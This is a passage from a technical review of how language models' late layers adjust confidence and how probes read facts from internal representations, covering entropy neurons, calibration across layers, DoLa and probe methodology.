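where $x$ is the final residual-stream vector, centred on zero, and $s(x)$ is its standard deviation, which is proportional to its length. Suppose the last layer adds a vector $n$ in directions that the unembedding barely reads, so that $W_U n \approx 0$. The new logits are

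$$z' = \frac{W_U (x + n)}{s(x+n)} \approx \frac{s(x)}{s(x+n)}\, z$$

The added vector contributes barely anything to any token's score directly, but it changes the length of the total, so the normalization rescales all the logits. If $x$ has length 10 and $n$ has length 7.5 at a right angle to it, the total has length 12.5. This multiplies all the logits by 0.8, and the probability of "Budapest" falls from 84% to 77%. A layer could also raise confidence by cancelling part of $x$ that lies in the unread directions, which would shorten the vector.

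Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, called entropy neurons, that use this route. Each neuron is one unit of an MLP block and adds a fixed output vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Entropy neurons have unusually large output vectors that barely change the differences between logits. This is odd, because weight decay should shrink large weights that do nothing useful. A decomposition of the unembedding showed that it maps roughly a dozen of the residual stream's 768 directions to nearly zero, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into those directions.

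To test whether entropy neurons act through normalization, researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's loss changed, once with the normalization free to respond and once with its scale held fixed. Over 25,600 tokens of web text, the two measurements barely differed for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They differed substantially for six entropy neurons, and for some of these, fixing the scale removed most of the effect. In LLaMA2 7B, replacing the activations of similar neurons changed the output's entropy but rarely the top token.

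The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small mostly lowers the model's confidence. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100-token passages, which makes the second copy easy to predict. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first copy, the model became more confident on the second copy, and the entropy of its output there fell by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

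Attention heads that detect repetition help drive this neuron, so its effect depends on the context. This qualifies the idea that scaling adds no knowledge, because a scaling factor that varies between prompts can carry information about how reliable an answer is, but not about which answer is correct. Stolfo and colleagues leave question answering to future work, so it is unclear how much these neurons affect responses to factual prompts.

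Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in models ranging from GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, to LLaMA2 7B. The final normalization accounts for about 80% of the neurons' effect in GPT-2, Phi-2 (a Microsoft model) and LLaMA2 7B, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma. This share seems to depend more on model family than on size, since it is similar in GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B, which is more than 50 times larger. Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, may be one cause, because they found that it enlarges the set of unread directions. The share measures how much of the effect passes through the normalization, not how strong the effect is, and the paper reports no trend in strength with model size.

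### Token-frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also describe neurons that shift each token's logit according to how common the token is. If $f_i$ is the frequency of token $i$ in the training text, the shift is roughly

$$\Delta z_i = a \left( \log f_i - \overline{\log f} \right)$$

where the bar denotes the average over the vocabulary. A positive $a$ promotes common tokens, and a negative $a$ promotes rare ones. Unlike a change of temperature, this can alter the ranking. Suppose "the" has a logit of 4.2, "Budapest" has 4, and "the" is 10,000 times as common. With $a = -0.05$, the gap shifts by 0.46 in favour of "Budapest", which now ranks first. "Budapest" would then seem to emerge at this layer, even though the neuron contributed nothing specific to Hungary. Since common words dominate early lens readings, as Gupta and colleagues found, a correction of this kind could account for some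 late emergence.

The main evidence comes from Pythia-410M, whose training text is public. When this model is less confident, its output tends to be closer to overall token frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues tested neurons by replacing their activations with averages, with and without holding the frequency component of the logits fixed. For some neurons, holding that component fixed removed much of the replacement's effect.

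One of these neurons lowers confidence by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones, which pushes the output towards the overall token frequencies. This is probably because the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants. Stolfo and colleagues also found such neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1B. They did not establish how the strength of the effect changes with model size, and none of these three models has more than about a billion parameters.

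### Residual sharpening

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, place the final change in confidence within a broader account of what happens at each depth. They propose four overlapping stages:

1. In detokenization, the first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. In feature engineering, the model builds up information about the context but makes little progress towards a prediction.
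3. In prediction ensembling, from about the halfway point, many components together turn that information into candidate tokens.
4. In residual sharpening, the last layers remove features that earlier layers needed but that now only add noise to the prediction.

Lad and colleagues found evidence for the last stage in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They multiplied each neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix to see which logits it changes. Prediction neurons strongly raise the logits of a small set of tokens, and suppression neurons strongly lower the logits of a small set. Prediction neurons become common around the middle of a model, peak at about 85% of its depth and then decline. Suppression neurons outnumber them in the final layers. The MLP blocks' output vectors are also largest in those layers, and the logit lens prediction keeps getting closer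 to the final output, in some models faster than in earlier layers.

Unlike a change of temperature, suppression neurons act on particular tokens. In the table above, this corresponds to lowering only "Vienna". Whether suppression requires factual knowledge depends on the token. The model must distinguish Hungary's capital from Austria's to rule out "Vienna", but it only has to recognize that the sentence calls for a name to rule out "located", which would also be grammatical. Counting suppression neurons does not distinguish these cases, and Lad and colleagues caution that factual recall may follow a more specific pattern than their averages over a million tokens show.

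The name "sharpening" is also only partly accurate. In some Pythia models, the entropy of the logit lens reading rises in the final layers, so the distribution becomes flatter. Lad and colleagues suggest that suppression neurons can suppress either the top token or the tokens competing with it. *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the version published at NeurIPS, still describes the suppression of irrelevant features and presents the overall account as a hypothesis.

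The study covers several model sizes in each family but does not give a trend with size for suppression neurons. It does report large differences between families. In Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer can be prediction neurons and 25% suppression neurons. These densities are 5–8 times those in GPT-2 and 3–7 times those in Pythia, but they don't measure how much the neurons change the probability of an answer.

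Depth did matter in a related experiment by Lad and colleagues. When they deleted a layer or swapped two adjacent ones, models with more layers were less affected, which suggests that a single layer usually matters less in a deeper model. The last layer can be an exception. Swapping the last two layers made the predictions of Pythia models very uncertain, while the answers of GPT-2 models largely stayed the same.

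### The confidence-correction phase

In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) measured how well confidence matches accuracy after every layer. They tested Phi-2, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, mainly on MMLU, whose questions cover 57 subjects. Each prompt contained a question, four options labelled A to D in random order, and the word "Answer:". They used the logit lens to calculate the probability of each letter after each layer.

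Their main measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, they group predictions by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average these gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a model is 90% confident on a group of questions but gets 70% right, the gap is 20 percentage points. They also report the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any group.

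In Phi-2 (layers 0 to 31), accuracy stays near the 25% expected from guessing until about layer 22, then rises and levels off at about layer 26. Calibration error keeps rising after accuracy has levelled off, peaks around layer 28, and falls over the last three layers. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the model becomes overconfident and then lowers its confidence while its accuracy barely changes. They call the final fall in calibration error a confidence-correction phase. The other three models show similar trends. The pattern is clearest on knowledge questions, because on reasoning tasks accuracy keeps rising gradually through the layers.

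However, part of the peak at layer 28 may come from the logit lens, which leaves out any constant vector that the remaining layers add. If that vector lies in directions the unembedding ignores, the lens overstates confidence. The last layers would still cause the drop, but the drop need not mean that the model made an overconfident prediction and then revised it. Repeating the measurement with a tuned lens could show how much of the peak remains.

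#### The test of the unread directions

Joshi and colleagues also tested whether the directions that entropy neurons use could explain the correction. They removed the 5%, 10% or 15% of directions that have the least effect on the unembedding's output. Accuracy hardly changed. Calibration sometimes improved slightly and sometimes worsened slightly, while the maximum calibration error varied more. They infer that these directions play a supporting role and that many layers help control confidence.

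Removing the weakest directions from the unembedding cannot rule out entropy neurons as the main cause. These neurons change the length of the residual-stream vector, and the normalization divides by that length before the unembedding is applied. Removing those directions does not affect the normalization, so the temperature effect remains. A more direct test would hold the normalization scale fixed, as Stolfo and colleagues did.

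#### The calibration direction

The next experiment looked for a direction that controls confidence. If $A_i$ is the residual-stream vector after layer $i$, the calibration direction for Phi-2 is the average direction of change over the last three layers:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{3} \sum_{i=29}^{31} \frac{A_i - A_{i-1}}{\lVert A_i - A_{i-1} \rVert}$$

Adding a small multiple of $\hat{c}$ to the residual stream reduced both calibration errors without reducing accuracy. A direction computed from humanities questions also worked for other MMLU subjects and for TruthfulQA. Joshi and colleagues found that the direction does not lie mainly in those the unembedding ignores, and they take this as a sign that it reflects a different mechanism from entropy neurons. But adding almost any vector to the residual stream can change its length, and therefore the temperature. A comparison with random vectors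 of the same length would show how much of the improvement depends on this particular direction.

The result did not generalize to Mistral or LLaMA-2, so models may adjust their confidence differently even within the study's narrow size range of about 3 to 8 billion parameters. The study leaves differences between model sizes to future work. Because all four of its models have 32 layers, it also can't show whether the correction takes a fixed number of layers or a fixed share of a model's depth.

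#### A correction that misses the model's errors

Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, applied the same measure to three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which labeled news articles from three collections as real or fake. With the original articles, all nine combinations of model and collection showed the same late correction. Llama ended with 87% accuracy and a calibration error of only 0.016 on one collection, but the correction was less complete on a harder one, where calibration errors ranged from 0.17 to 0.29.

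Singh and colleagues then used versions of the articles that another language model had rewritten in the style of particular publications. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original level, while the calibration error rose by 0.23 to 0.35. In one collection, confidence stayed near 95% in the upper layers even though accuracy was no better than guessing. In a separate comparison, sensational or emotional rewrites caused most of the drop in performance, and neutral ones had little effect.

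If the last layers lowered confidence by detecting individual mistakes, they should have lowered it more on the rewritten articles. The result fits better with an adjustment that works on familiar kinds of text but fails when accuracy drops for an unfamiliar reason. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrites may be unusual enough to hurt performance on any task, and they have not yet tested the same articles on a different task.

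The two studies may also define confidence differently. Singh and colleagues take the most probable token in the entire vocabulary as the model's answer, which they describe as the original method. Under that rule, accuracy starts near zero in the early layers. The 25% in Joshi and colleagues' results suggests that they compared only the option letters. When Singh and colleagues tried both definitions, the large effects differed by at most about 0.05. All their models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, so their study provides no evidence about the effect of model size.

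### When late changes reflect the facts

Late changes in confidence can also depend on what a model has learned. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) further trained two versions of each of four existing models on invented biographies. The training data for one version included conflicting biographies of some people, for example with two different universities, while the data for the other had only one biography per person.

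In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the entropy of the logit lens reading fell together in both versions until layer 40. It then kept falling towards zero in the version without conflicts but rose towards 1 bit in the version with them. The other three models behaved similarly. An even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit, so the rise would be expected if the second university gained probability at the end. A single temperature for every prompt in both versions could not produce this contrast.

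Pham and colleagues also showed that late layers affect which fact the model gives. They replaced the output of one attention layer at the last token with its output from a prompt about someone who had attended the other university. The most effective layer was a late one in every model, and replacing its output switched the answer in 24% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. This agrees with the standard account of factual recall.

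The effect on real facts was weaker. A variant of the method that takes the replacement from the model without conflicts switched 14–43% of those answers. Facts learned in a short round of extra training may also be easier to shift than facts from pretraining. The four models come from different families and have 1 to 4 billion parameters, so the study cannot separate the effects of size and family.

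### Contrasting early and late layers

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for generating more factual text that assumes later layers add facts. The paper illustrates this with the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" is a plausible guess throughout the layers, while the correct answer, "Olympia", gains probability only in the later ones. If that pattern is common, comparing an early layer's predictions with the final layer's should reveal the correct answer.

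At each step, DoLa applies the logit lens to a set of candidate layers and selects the layer $M$ whose distribution differs most from the final one. It then scores each token $x$ by

$$F(x) = \log \frac{p_x^{L}}{p_x^{M}}$$

and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. It considers only tokens whose final probability is at least a set fraction of the highest one, usually a tenth, to keep absurd tokens from winning because of a large relative gain. Suppose "Seattle" goes from 0.40 to 0.45 and "Olympia" from 0.05 to 0.40. The model would normally choose "Seattle", but the ratios are 1.1 and 8, so DoLa gives "Olympia" about 88%.

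The method depends on selective changes. If the later layers only multiplied the early logits $z_x$ by $c$, the score would be

$$F(x) = (c - 1)\, z_x + \text{constant}$$

For $c > 1$, DoLa leaves the ranking unchanged. For $c < 1$, when the later layers lower confidence, it reverses the ranking of the tokens still under consideration. DoLa can therefore improve answers only where the later layers favour correct tokens over incorrect ones by more than a change in temperature would.

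Chuang and colleagues saw signs of this in the 32-layer LLaMA-7B. The readings for names and dates, such as those in an answer about Wole Soyinka's Nobel Prize, still differed strongly from the final output in the upper layers, while the readings for function words and words copied from the question had nearly settled by the middle layers. On TruthfulQA, DoLa raised the share of questions on which the model scored the correct answer highest from 25.6% to 32.2%, and the average share of probability on correct answers from 40.6% to 63.8%.

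*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) repeated the test on ten models from seven families. It found that the original study had summed the scores $F$ over an answer's tokens as if they were log-probabilities, which can reward or penalize an answer for its length. Scoring the answers correctly reduced LLaMA-7B's 63.8% to 52%, still well above the baseline. Pythia-6.9B also improved on TruthfulQA but got worse on FACTOR, a test in which a model picks the factual completion of a news text. The other eight models gained little or nothing, even with the best settings for each, and some did worse.

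Both studies cover models of different sizes. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of TruthfulQA questions answered correctly. The two larger figures for the original LLaMA models come from the uncorrected scoring, although the correction did not change the rounded 7B result on this measure.

| Family | Smaller model | Change | Larger model | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
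| LLaMA | 7B | +6.6 | 65B | +0.3 | Chuang and colleagues |
| Llama 2 | 7B | 0 | 70B | −3 | Da Silva and colleagues |
| Llama 3 | 8B | 0 | 70B | 0 | Da Silva and colleagues |
| Qwen 2 | 7B | −2 | 72B | −5 | Da Silva and colleagues |

The gain does not grow with size in any of the four families. In the original LLaMA family, it was also close to zero at 13B (+0.6) and negative at 33B (−1.2). Other measures in the original study stayed high for the larger models, but the scoring error had inflated one of them. So contrasting layers does not seem to extract more factual information from larger models.

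That result is weaker evidence about whether late layers add facts. Da Silva and colleagues plotted the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers across the layers and found that both stay low, then begin to rise sharply at the same layer. Before that layer, the probabilities therefore do little to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. If an early layer gives all the candidate answers about the same probability, subtracting its output leaves the model's original ranking unchanged. DoLa would then fail even if the late layers supplied all the factual information, because it works only when an early layer already favours the wrong answer.

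## What probes find inside models of different sizes

The logit lens and the tuned lens detect a fact only once its answer ranks among the likely next tokens. A probe, which is a small classifier or regression trained to read one property from a model's vectors, can detect it in earlier layers. In *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, Lei and Cooper (2025) used probes to read the atomic numbers of chemical elements from the middle layers of Llama models. When Llama-3-8B processed "The atomic number of Mg is", the token "12" entered the logit lens's top 50 only in a much later layer.

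### How a linear probe works

A linear probe for atomic numbers at layer 10 takes four steps:

1. Run the model on prompts about many elements, and save the layer-10 vector $x_i$ for each prompt.
2. Label each vector with the true atomic number $y_i$.
3. Fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the prediction $\hat{y}_i = w \cdot x_i + b$ comes as close as possible to the labels.
4. Score the predictions on prompts that the fit did not use.

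Repeating this at every layer gives a curve. For numerical properties the usual score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average label. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. If the true values are 10, 20 and 30 and the predictions are 12, 20 and 28, $R^2$ is 0.96. For yes-or-no properties the score is usually accuracy.

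Most studies use cross-validation, which splits the examples into several groups, or folds. The experimenter trains the probe on all but one fold, tests it on the remaining one, repeats this for each fold, and averages the scores.

### Places, dates and true statements

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained linear probes on the vectors that Llama 2 and Pythia models compute for the names of places and events. The probes predicted the places' coordinates and the events' dates. Their scores rose through roughly the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and were generally higher for larger models.

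*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) probed how models represent true and false statements, such as sentences that place a city in the right or wrong country. Among Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the larger ones separated true from false more consistently across different kinds of statement. *Exploring Concept Depth* (2024) trained classifiers on the layers of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The classifiers reached their best accuracy in shallower layers on easy tasks than on hard ones, and they tended to peak earlier in the larger models of a family.

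This early work finds that information is easier to read from larger models, but it doesn't place the improvement in the last layers. A curve that levels off halfway up shows that the later layers still contain the information, but doesn't show that they encode it more sharply.

### Relations between objects in a 3B and a 70B model

*Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, 2025) compared probe curves in Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (80 layers). The probes tested whether an object has a certain feature ("An apple" is edible), whether two things are related ("church" and "organ"), or whether an analogy is valid ("Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken"). The layer ranges below show where these properties were most readable.

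| Property | 3B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Relations between two items | Layers 8–12 (29–43% of depth) | Layers 12–16 (15–20%) and 25–33 (31–41%) |
| Analogies between four items | Layers 10–15 (36–54%) | The same two ranges |

Features of single objects were most readable even earlier in the 3B model, at layers 2–7, then became less readable before recovering a little in the final layers.

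The comparison is ambiguous because the large model has two peaks, and each supports a different account. The first comes only a few layers later than the small model's peak for relations, as one would expect if the process took a roughly fixed number of steps. The second falls at almost the same relative depth as the small model's peak, which would fit a process that stretches in proportion to the number of layers.

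Bogdan treats the double peak as an emergent effect of scale, but the evidence comes from one pair of models, and only the larger one is post-trained. The peaks are also clearer in what the attention and MLP blocks add to the residual stream than in the stream itself. Scaled to 28 layers, the two peaks would fall at about layers 4–6 and 9–12, where they might be hard to tell apart.

The two models reached similar maximum accuracy on whether an object is likely to appear in a scene and whether two words are related. The larger model did better on less obvious properties, such as whether a particular animal would eat a particular food, and on analogies with the third and fourth words swapped. Similarly, model size improves factual recall most on items that are hard for smaller models.

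The depth of a peak also depends on the text. When about 100 words of unrelated filler followed the target phrase and the probe read the last word, the peaks moved to deeper layers. In the 70B model, the residual stream then represented the phrase most strongly at around layer 35, or 44% of the depth. The model had to move the information from the phrase to the last word, so a late peak can reflect distance in the text rather than how the model stores the property.

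These properties differ somewhat from facts like the Hungary example. It is general knowledge that a church may contain an organ, and a model can infer much of this kind of knowledge from which words tend to occur together.

### Properties of chemical elements

Lei and Cooper probed facts more directly. They put the first 50 elements into 11 sentence templates to make prompts such as "The atomic number of Mg is" and "Mg's atomic number is". At each layer, they used linear probes to predict the element's atomic number, atomic mass, group, period or electronegativity from the last token's vector.

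$R^2$ was high in the middle layers and again in the last ones. There was no reason to expect it to reach 1, because even the vectors for the number tokens 1 to 50 don't lie exactly along a line (a linear fit to them gives an $R^2$ of 0.98).

The next test measured how well a probe could read an element's group (its column in the periodic table) from prompts that were only about its atomic number. Through the middle layers, the probe did as well on these prompts as on prompts about the group, but its score on the atomic-number prompts dropped sharply in the later layers. The middle layers therefore contained information about the group even when the prompt was not about it, and the later layers kept less of that information.

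In Llama-3.1-70B, probes for different properties used overlapping directions in the middle layers and more distinct ones in the late layers. Late layers could therefore encode a fact more sharply in the sense that the requested property is easier to separate from related ones. The published curves for this separation cover only the 70B model, so they don't show whether the effect grows with size.

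### What a probe score can hide

A higher score in a larger model need not mean that the model encodes the property more sharply. The simplest reason is width. Suppose each of a vector's $d$ dimensions carries the same weak evidence about a yes-or-no property, with an average of $\delta$ for "yes" and $-\delta$ for "no" and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. If both answers are equally common, the best linear probe adds up all the dimensions, and its accuracy is

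$$\Phi(\delta \sqrt{d})$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Llama-3.2-3B has vectors of 3,072 numbers and Llama-3.3-70B has vectors of 8,192. If the probe reached 79% on the smaller model, it would reach 90% on the larger one even though no single dimension had become more informative. The wider vector does contain more evidence in total, but it spreads that evidence over more dimensions.

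This difference disappears if both probes use the same number of dimensions. With 1,000 random dimensions from each model, both would score 68% in this idealized case. Real dimensions are neither independent nor equally informative, so the effect of width has to be measured. Neither Bogdan nor Lei and Cooper matched the number of dimensions between models. Width matters much less for the position of a peak, because every layer of a model has the same number of dimensions.

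A probe can also memorize its training examples. With more dimensions than examples, a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, including random ones. Lei and Cooper had 550 prompts for each property, far fewer than the 8,192 dimensions of their largest model, so a probe's accuracy there is informative only if the test examples are new.

The test prompts may have been too similar to the training prompts. Each element appears in 11 prompts, so random folds would put some prompts about magnesium in the training set and others in the test set. A probe could then identify magnesium and output the number it learned in training, even if the model doesn't encode atomic numbers. Lei and Cooper describe ordinary five-fold cross-validation and don't mention keeping all the prompts about an element in the same fold.

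Holding out whole entities tests whether a probe generalizes beyond the ones it was trained on. Gurnee and Tegmark held out entire countries, for example, and their probes did worse on places there but still better than chance. In one test, Bogdan kept all the pairs with the same object in one fold. In another, he trained probes on plant-eating animals and tested them on meat-eaters, which makes it harder for a probe to succeed by remembering particular animals or foods.

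Shuffling the labels can test for memorization, depending on how they are shuffled. If each prompt gets its own random number, a probe has nothing consistent to memorize and should fail on the test prompts. If an element such as magnesium instead gets the same wrong number in all 11 of its prompts, a probe can succeed only by recognizing the element. A good score in the second case would mean that the original score could also have come from recognition.

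### Replacing a vector to test a probe

Lei and Cooper's intervention gives stronger evidence than their probe scores. At layer 20 of the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B, they replaced the last token's vector with one they had constructed for the target element, then checked which atomic number the model gave. They constructed the replacement without the target's own vector, using the vectors of the other elements and an assumed geometry, such as a spiral that rises with atomic number and turns with the element's group.

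| Assumed geometry | Answers within 2 of the correct atomic number |
|---|---|
| Spiral that widens as atomic number rises | 72% |
| Straight line along atomic number | 38% |
| Straight line with shuffled atomic numbers | 10% |
| Spiral with shuffled angles | 20% |
| Widening spiral, tested with prompts about plain numbers | 48% |

Shuffling removed most of the effect, so the correct structure matters. But in the last row, prompts that never mention an element still reached 48%, more than the straight line did with prompts about elements. Some of the spiral's success may therefore come from how the model represents numbers in general.

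The experiment also showed that a property can be easy to read at a layer where changing it no longer has the expected effect. Replacement became effective by layer 20, but after layer 30 errors rose sharply because the model started to output words instead of numbers. Probes could still read atomic numbers in the last layers. One explanation Lei and Cooper offer is that the experiment changed only one token position, and the other positions had by then already determined what the model would write.

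### Hidden knowledge in three models of similar size

Gekhman and colleagues designed their test of hidden knowledge to avoid several of the problems above. Their knowledge score, $K$, is the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. They count a model as having hidden knowledge if the probe's average $K$ is significantly higher than that of every external score, which is a score based only on output probabilities.

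The answer to each question was a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. Gekhman and colleagues excluded capitals because there are only about 200, which makes guessing too easy. For each question, they collected 1,001 answers from the model and added the true answer when it was missing, which happened for 64% of questions. They used a larger language model from another family to judge which answers were correct.

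The researchers compared the probe with three external scores. Two used the model's probability of generating the answer, with and without an adjustment for length. For the third, called P(True), they showed the model an answer and measured the probability that it would judge the answer correct. The probe read the model's vector after the question and answer. They trained one probe per layer and kept the layer that did best on a separate set of about 200 questions, so the result is one score per model rather than a score for each layer.

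Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on an unusual set of examples. They used 2,000 questions that the model had answered correctly, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one that the same model had generated. They chose these pairs to avoid two problems. If a probe trains on whatever answers a model gives, most correct answers come from questions the model can reliably answer and most wrong ones from questions it can't, so the probe could learn to tell the questions apart instead of the answers. If the wrong answers are invented, the model may assign them low probability, and the probe may learn to detect only that. Gekhman and colleagues did not test how much either alternative would have distorted the results.

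They also removed training questions that appeared in the test set. For relations between two things of the same type, such as marriage, they made sure that no subject of a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse.

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, which makes "BMW" a tempting answer. Gemma-2-9B gave the following scores:

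| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

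The probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones, so its $K$ is perfect, but it gives neither correct answer a probability above 0.5. A high $K$ is therefore not evidence of a sharp encoding.

The probe outperformed the external scores on all four kinds of question in every model. The gap was 57% in Gemma and 14% in Llama, and P(True) explains much of that difference. P(True) was the best external score in every case, and in Llama it came much closer to the probe than the two generation scores did. Llama's small gap therefore reflects how well it recognizes correct answers rather than how readily it generates them.

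These percentages are also relative to the best external score, so the same 0.1 rise in $K$ counts as a 20% gap when it starts from 0.5 but 12.5% when it starts from 0.8. The probe learned from 2,000 labelled questions, while the external scores had no training on the task, so some of the probe's advantage may come from that training.

The models rank differently on a practical test. Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose the best of 1,000 sampled answers. Compared with the model's default answer, this raised accuracy from 22.1% to 25.4% for Llama and from 18.8% to 22.0% for Mistral-7B, but only from 22.7% to 23.7% for Gemma, which had the largest gap in $K$. To choose correctly, the probe must rank a right answer above every wrong one, whereas a partly correct ranking still raises $K$.

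All three models tested have 7 to 9 billion parameters, because the test took too much compute to run on larger ones. The results therefore can't show whether hidden knowledge grows or shrinks with model size.

### Readable information that the model does not use

A probe finds a correlation between a model's vectors and labels, but the model may use only part of this information, or none of it. In the Bau Lab's tests, a probe could decode the answer several layers before that information affected the output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models, estimates how much of the information can go unused.

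The study uses the J-lens, the readout that found "Texas" early in Gemma-3-4B. For each layer $\ell$, it measures how small changes to the vector affect the model's final vectors at the same and later positions. The average over 1,000 prompts is a matrix $J_{\ell}$, which the lens applies before the usual unembedding:

$$p^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(J_{\ell}\, x^{\ell})\right)$$

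If $J_{\ell}$ is the identity matrix, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. The J-lens is meant to find content that the model is generally disposed to put into words, now or later in the text. Unlike the tuned lens, it is not trained on the model's eventual predictions.

The researchers then built probes for unspoken steps in a chain of facts. For example, to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a model must first identify the animal as a spider. The researchers split each probe's direction into a part that 25 J-lens vectors could reproduce and a remainder. The J-lens part carried only about 10–15% of the variance. Across 90 prompts, swapping that part for another concept's J-lens part changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the remainder from acting through the J-lens directions.

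The J-lens selects directions for their effect on the output, so they were bound to have some advantage, but they had it while accounting for surprisingly little of the probe's variance. Two models could therefore have equally accurate probes while differing in how much of the probed information affects their answers. An intervention can detect this difference, which probe scores don't measure.

The same study compares models on a similar test with 50 prompts. Swapping the unspoken step using J-lens vectors gave the expected answer in 54% of trials for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Haiku is the smallest of the three, but Anthropic has not published their parameter counts. If each prompt counted once, Haiku would have 27 successes and the other two 35 each, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. The test also doesn't measure the depth at which the models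 represent the fact.

### Middle layers or late layers

The Claude study gives its most detailed results on depth for Sonnet 4.5. J-lens readings carry little meaningful content in the first third of that model, though the lens may be failing to read content that is there. From about 38% to 92% of the depth, the readings show concepts that persist across several words, and in the last few layers they switch to showing the next token. The boundaries between these stages are more gradual in some models.

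One experiment in the study measures sharpness almost directly. The researchers replaced a country's name with a blend of two countries' input vectors and gradually changed the proportions. In the early layers, the model's vector shifted smoothly with the blend. From about 38% of the depth, it stayed near one country until the blend crossed a threshold, then jumped to the other. This marked sharpening occurred well before the late layers. The experiment did not use the J-lens, and it tested how the model represents which country it has read, not facts about that country.

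Probes also show that properties usually become readable in the first half of a model, and they are often most readable there or near the middle. Late layers can be just as readable when the fact is the next thing the model will write, as in the prompts about atomic numbers. Much of the information is present before the steep late rise in a lens curve, so that rise shouldn't be described as the point where the model encodes the fact.

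Model size may affect how much information about a fact remains in the later layers. Lei and Cooper compared prompts that end just before the fact with questions such as "What is the group of Mg?", which a model typically starts answering with a word like "The". For the questions, $R^2$ fell in the later layers as the models shifted to predicting the wording of the reply, and it fell more in smaller models. This is the clearest probe result in favour of larger models encoding facts better in their later layers, but it covers only one property of 50 elements, and the larger model's wider vectors could explain some of it. Wider vectors may have room for both the fact and the next word. If so, the larger model would preserve the fact for longer without encoding it more sharply than in its middle layers.

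## Whether higher confidence reflects better knowledge

Suppose a large model and a small one both correctly name Budapest as the capital of Hungary, the large one with a probability of 0.9 and the small one with 0.6. To tell whether the large model's higher confidence reflects better knowledge, we have to measure how often each model is right when it gives probabilities like these, using questions that include ones it gets wrong.

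### Accuracy, calibration, resolution and sharpness

Three hypothetical models each answer 60 of the same 100 questions correctly. Model A gives its answer a probability of 0.6 every time. Model B gives 0.9 on 60 questions, of which it gets 54 right, and 0.15 on the other 40, of which it gets 6 right. Model C gives 0.9 every time.

Their accuracy is the same, but A and B are calibrated and C is overconfident. The difference shows in the expected calibration error (ECE), which Joshi and colleagues measured after every layer:

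$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in confidence group $m$, $N$ is the total, and $\mathrm{acc}_m$ and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ are the group's accuracy and average confidence. A and B both score 0, and C scores 0.30.

A calibration error of zero doesn't make a model useful. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that assigns 25% to each of four options on every question. It is perfectly calibrated and knows nothing. The Brier score detects this better, because it compares each confidence $f_i$ with the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

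$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (f_i - o_i)^2$$

If every prediction in a group has the same confidence, the score splits exactly into three parts:

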